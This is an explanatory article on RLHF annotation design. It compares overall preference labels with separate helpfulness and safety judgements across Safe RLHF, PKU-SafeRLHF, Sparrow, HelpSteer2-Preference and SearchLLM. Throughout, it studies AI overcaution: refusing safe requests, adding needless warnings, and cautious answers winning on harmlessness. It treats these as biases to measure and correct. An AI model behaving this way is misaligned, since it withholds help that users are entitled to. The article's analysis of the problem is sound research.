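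Experts will disagree on some pairs, especially when the question is how much risk people should take. Kern and colleagues faced the same difficulty with hate speech. They argue that if a tweet has a true label, the effect of the screen is an error in the data, but if the labels from different screens are equally valid, the researcher has changed what the model learns just by choosing a layout. They recommend documenting the layout and collecting labels on several versions so that the data doesn't depend on only one.

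## Does judging helpfulness and safety separately reduce the bias?

Annotators who pick an overall winner also decide how much risk a useful answer may carry. Two annotators can agree that the direct ibuprofen answer is more helpful and that the one with warnings is safer, and still choose differently. Suppose both would score the answers like this, out of 10:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with equal weights |
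| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 8 | 5 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| With warnings | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

An annotator who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 picks the direct answer, and one who weighs helpfulness and safety equally picks the one with warnings. They disagree about how much helpfulness should count relative to safety, but the developer sees only their choices, which look like a disagreement about the answers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) studies how much discretion annotators have in datasets used for safety training, including HH-RLHF.

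If the developer asks about helpfulness and safety separately, both annotators give the same two labels, and the developer has to choose how to weight them. If the finished model turns out too cautious, the developer can change the weights without collecting new labels. Separate questions should also block the prominence effect, because annotators no longer weigh safety against helpfulness. They would not remove biases in how safe or helpful an answer seems, such as a tendency to rate longer answers as more helpful.

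Choosing the weights is hard because a ranking records which answer is safer but not by how much. Suppose 95% of annotators say that the answer with warnings is safer, and 60% say that the direct one is more helpful. Bradley-Terry models would give a gap of 2.94 between the answers' safety scores and 0.41 between their helpfulness scores. These gaps reflect how consistently annotators choose one answer, so the safety gap would be just as large if the warnings protected hardly anyone. A developer who added the scores without weighting them would strongly favour the answer with warnings.

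### Safe RLHF: a limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues split annotation into two stages. Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as self-harm or financial crime. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The researchers trained an ordinary reward model, R, on the helpfulness rankings. They trained a cost model, C, on the harmlessness rankings and the safe/unsafe labels together, so that harmful answers get positive scores and safe ones negative scores. The assistant's training then aims to

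maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, E is the average over both, and d is a number that the developer chooses. A larger d makes the limit stricter. In practice the algorithm maximises R − λC and keeps adjusting λ, the price of harm in units of helpfulness. The price rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below, so a model that is already safe enough gains less and less from extra caution.

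Suppose a direct answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and a cautious one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −3. With d = 0, the model can give the direct answer up to 75% of the time, because the average cost is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0. With d = 3, it can never give the direct answer. Dai and colleagues set d to 0 in their first round of training and to 3 in the next two. One weakness of the method is that very safe answers can offset harmful ones, because the limit applies only to the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which builds on this method, adds that Safe RLHF lacks a formal guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit.

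Asking about helpfulness and safety separately did make annotators more consistent. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the overall ones.

A model trained on the overall preferences became clearly more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. If asking a single question made models overcautious, we would expect the opposite. However, the training method changed along with the question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the question's effect. GPT-4 also judged the results, and it may have rated refusals too favorably.

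After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges rated the model higher for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The gain in helpfulness suggests the model hadn't just learned to refuse everything. But many of the prompts came from safety categories or attempts to provoke harm, and the main results don't include how often the model refused safe requests.

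### The same pairs, labelled both ways

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), from the same university, makes a closer comparison. Ji, Hong and colleagues collected both overall and separate preferences for the same pairs of answers. Starting from three small models, they used the overall preferences for ordinary RLHF and the separate ones for Safe RLHF. The table shows how often each trained model beat the version it started from.

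| Starting model | Helpfulness, one question | Helpfulness, separate questions | Harmlessness, one question | Harmlessness, separate questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

The models trained on separate helpfulness and safety preferences did better on both, so they don't seem to have become safer by being less helpful. But the training method again differed between the two conditions.

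The prompts are a bigger problem for studying overcaution. AI models wrote 77.6% of them and were told to produce harmful questions, so there were few safe requests for a model to refuse wrongly. A refusal could even do well on helpfulness. The guidelines ranked a refusal with reasons and safety advice above a bare "Sorry, I can't help you" because it gave more information. Neither project reported how often cautious answers won under each kind of question put to annotators, so the effect on b is unknown.

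### Sparrow: one rule at a time

"Which answer is safer?" is still a broad question. DeepMind asked much narrower ones for Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues trained it with 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice."

Raters did two tasks. In one, they read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several ways to continue it. In the other, they saw a single rule, tried to make the model break it, and then judged whether it had. The researchers trained one reward model on the preferences and another to predict rule-breaking. They rescaled both scores to have the same spread, then added them together with small automatic rewards for things like conciseness. This gave a typical improvement in preference the same weight as a typical improvement in following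 the rules, a weighting that no rater had chosen.

In a test of whether specific rules help, raters judged the same conversations against a general rule about harm and against the specific rules. Raters agreed more when using the specific rules. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for whether a conversation broke any specific rule and 0.37 for whether it broke the general one. The specific labels were also better for training classifiers. A classifier that assessed one rule at a time ranked a rule-breaking conversation above a compliant one 85% of the time, while one trained to predict harm in general did so 77% of the time.

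Raters preferred Sparrow to the baseline models, and it broke the rule in only 8% of conversations where people were trying to make it do so. The main measures didn't include over-refusal, but one test covered a form of caution. On questions about people that couldn't be answered from the information given, the trained model became less likely to say it didn't know and tended to rely on stereotypes instead. So asking about safety separately didn't preserve useful expressions of uncertainty.

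A specific rule can also require caution. Sparrow had a rule against giving medical advice, which the direct ibuprofen answer might well break. Glaese and colleagues counted Sparrow's refusals to answer medical questions as correct. This caution comes from the developer's policy, and a better rating interface would only help raters enforce it more consistently.

### HelpSteer2-Preference: ratings before a comparison

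For Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had annotators rate each answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The same annotators then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal judgments.

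Here the developer's guidelines told annotators to prioritize instruction-following, then correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. Refusing an ordinary request therefore loses on the first criterion. Under correctness, an answer that expresses uncertainty should win when the question has no definite answer. Irrelevant information counts against an answer only under clarity, so an answer with a pointless caveat may still win if it is slightly better formatted.

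Annotators agreed moderately on the raw comparisons, with a weighted kappa of 0.49. Kappa rose to 0.88 after the researchers removed outlying judgements and pairs without a clear preference, but that figure applies only to the data they kept. The comparisons closely followed the earlier helpfulness ratings (a correlation of 0.90). But annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the comparisons added information that the ratings had missed.

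Wang and colleagues did not get a better reward model by training on more attributes. Their model trained on helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0 on the benchmark RewardBench, and the one trained on all five attributes scored 92.4. However, they were measuring overall quality rather than over-refusal. Their data also had no safety attribute and excluded unsafe content, so the results don't establish what happens when annotators judge safety separately.

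### A gate instead of a sum

These projects all used models that are now several generations old. A more recent system, SearchLLM, writes answers to searches on the Chinese social platform RedNote. As Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, experts score answers one at a time and then rank them side by side. The developers use these judgements to calibrate AI judges, which grade the answers during training together with automatic checks. The reward is

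R = B × U

where B combines "bottom-line" scores for things like factual grounding and format, and U is a weighted average of qualities such as usefulness and conciseness. Experts set the weights in U. B is a geometric mean with a small constant added to prevent it from reaching zero. If there are three bottom-line scores and all are 1, B is 1. If one of them falls to 0 and the constant is 0.01, B falls to about 0.21, so even a very useful answer loses almost four fifths of its reward.

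This design has an advantage over asking which answer is safer. B can't rise above 1, so adding another warning to an answer that already passes every check doesn't raise B and may lose points for conciseness. The bottom-line checks can still require caution, since they include refusing when the search results don't contain enough evidence.

In live tests, Wu and colleagues found that a measure of how often people made real use of the answers rose by 1.03%, while repeat searches fell by 2.81%. Both measures reflect overall usefulness, so a model could improve on them while still refusing some safe requests.

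Scoring answers one at a time also brings back differences in how people use a scale, which Zhao and colleagues found among their art experts. But comparisons don't remove personal habits entirely, since some of those experts never declared a tie and others did so in up to 25.7% of comparisons.

### When one judgement colours another

These designs all assume that people can judge one quality without being influenced by another. When they can't, the result is called a halo effect. For example, an annotator who approves of an answer's caution may also rate it as more helpful. Dai and colleagues learned from their annotation team that crowdworkers might struggle to separate helpfulness from safety, and wrote guides to explain the difference.

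One example from PKU-SafeRLHF may show a halo effect. A user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer gives instructions, while the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. The second answer won on both harmlessness and helpfulness. The annotators may have thought that a lawyer would be more useful to the user, or their disapproval of the first answer may have affected both judgements.

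Even a modest halo effect could undo the developer's weighting. In the ibuprofen example, the answer with warnings is 3 points safer and 2 points less helpful, so it loses by 0.5 with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. If a quarter of the safety gap spills over into the helpfulness score, the helpfulness gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.25, and the answer with warnings narrowly wins:

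0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1.25 ≈ +0.03

The developer has then counted safety twice without knowing it. None of these projects seems to have tested for this directly. A simple test would have some annotators answer both questions and others only one. If the two judgments correlate more strongly when the same person makes both, a halo effect is the likely reason.

AI assistance could have a similar influence. Ji and colleagues showed annotators GPT-4's suggested safety labels and reasoning. At RedNote, one group of annotators sees the AI judge's reasoning and another doesn't, and senior experts settle the conflicts. Comparing the two groups would show how much seeing the reasoning affects annotators' judgments.

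### Cost and missing questions

Separate judgements take more time. Two people checking a conversation against all 23 of Sparrow's rules would make 46 judgements. To avoid fatigue, Glaese and colleagues asked each rater to consider at most five rules per conversation. In a project before PKU-SafeRLHF, the team that checked 10% of the labels became the main bottleneck. Ji and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 make the first check, and returned a batch for relabelling if less than 80% of the sample passed. This saves money but gives annotators a reason to agree with GPT-4.

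A list of questions can also leave something out. When Glaese and colleagues asked people to provoke any kind of harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a harm that none of the specific rules covered. Similarly, if no question covers forms of needless caution such as a preachy tone or an irrelevant warning, annotators can't mark a response down for them. This is a good reason to keep an overall preference question alongside the specific ones, as Sparrow and HelpSteer2-Preference did.

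### The refusal that always looks safest

A refusal can win every comparison on harmlessness, even on the ibuprofen question. Asking about helpfulness separately doesn't change that. It only gives the developer a helpfulness score to weigh against the harmlessness score, as Anthropic did in 2022 with separate datasets for the two.

Forcing annotators to rank answers by safety makes the bias toward cautious answers worse. Ji and colleagues required annotators to say which answer was safer even when both had the same level of harm, unless the content was very similar. If both answers are safe, the label can then favor unnecessary caution.

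In a pairwise comparison, the "safer" answer may still be unsafe, and the rejected answer may be safe. When *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check pairs from two datasets, the model classified 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF as safe. A yes-or-no safety label like the one in Safe RLHF avoids both problems, as long as the developer treats two safe answers as equally safe.

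Another remedy is to give refusals lower safety scores. Under the guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also handle images, a simple refusal scores 0 for harmlessness, and only detailed, well-reasoned responses score 2 or 3. A curt refusal then no longer wins automatically, but a long, thoughtful refusal of a harmless request still might. Part of the reason given for the 0 is that a bare refusal doesn't help the conversation, so the safety score again partly measures helpfulness.

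A more direct solution is to ask annotators whether the caution was needed. For the test questions in *FalseReject*, human annotators judged whether each request called for a direct refusal or could be answered safely in a suitable context. A developer could ask annotators this before showing them any answers, so that a reassuring refusal can't influence their judgment, and then ask whether each answer's caution was appropriate.

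| Caution in the ibuprofen answer | Could it win on harmlessness against the direct answer? | Is it needed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing to answer | Yes | No, because the question is safe to answer |
| Warning about stomach ulcers and kidney disease | Yes | Yes, for some readers |
| Advice to call an ambulance after one tablet | Yes | No |

The developer can then subtract points for needless caution, much as OpenAI's rule-based rewards do for refusals of safe requests.

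The scoring still has to cover more than refusals. *FalseReject* distinguishes direct refusal, safe partial compliance and full compliance. Its combined measure gives credit for safe partial compliance on both harmful and harmless requests, so a model that gave every user a safe partial answer would get a perfect score on both. To detect this overcaution, annotators would also have to say whether the answer left out anything it could safely have included.
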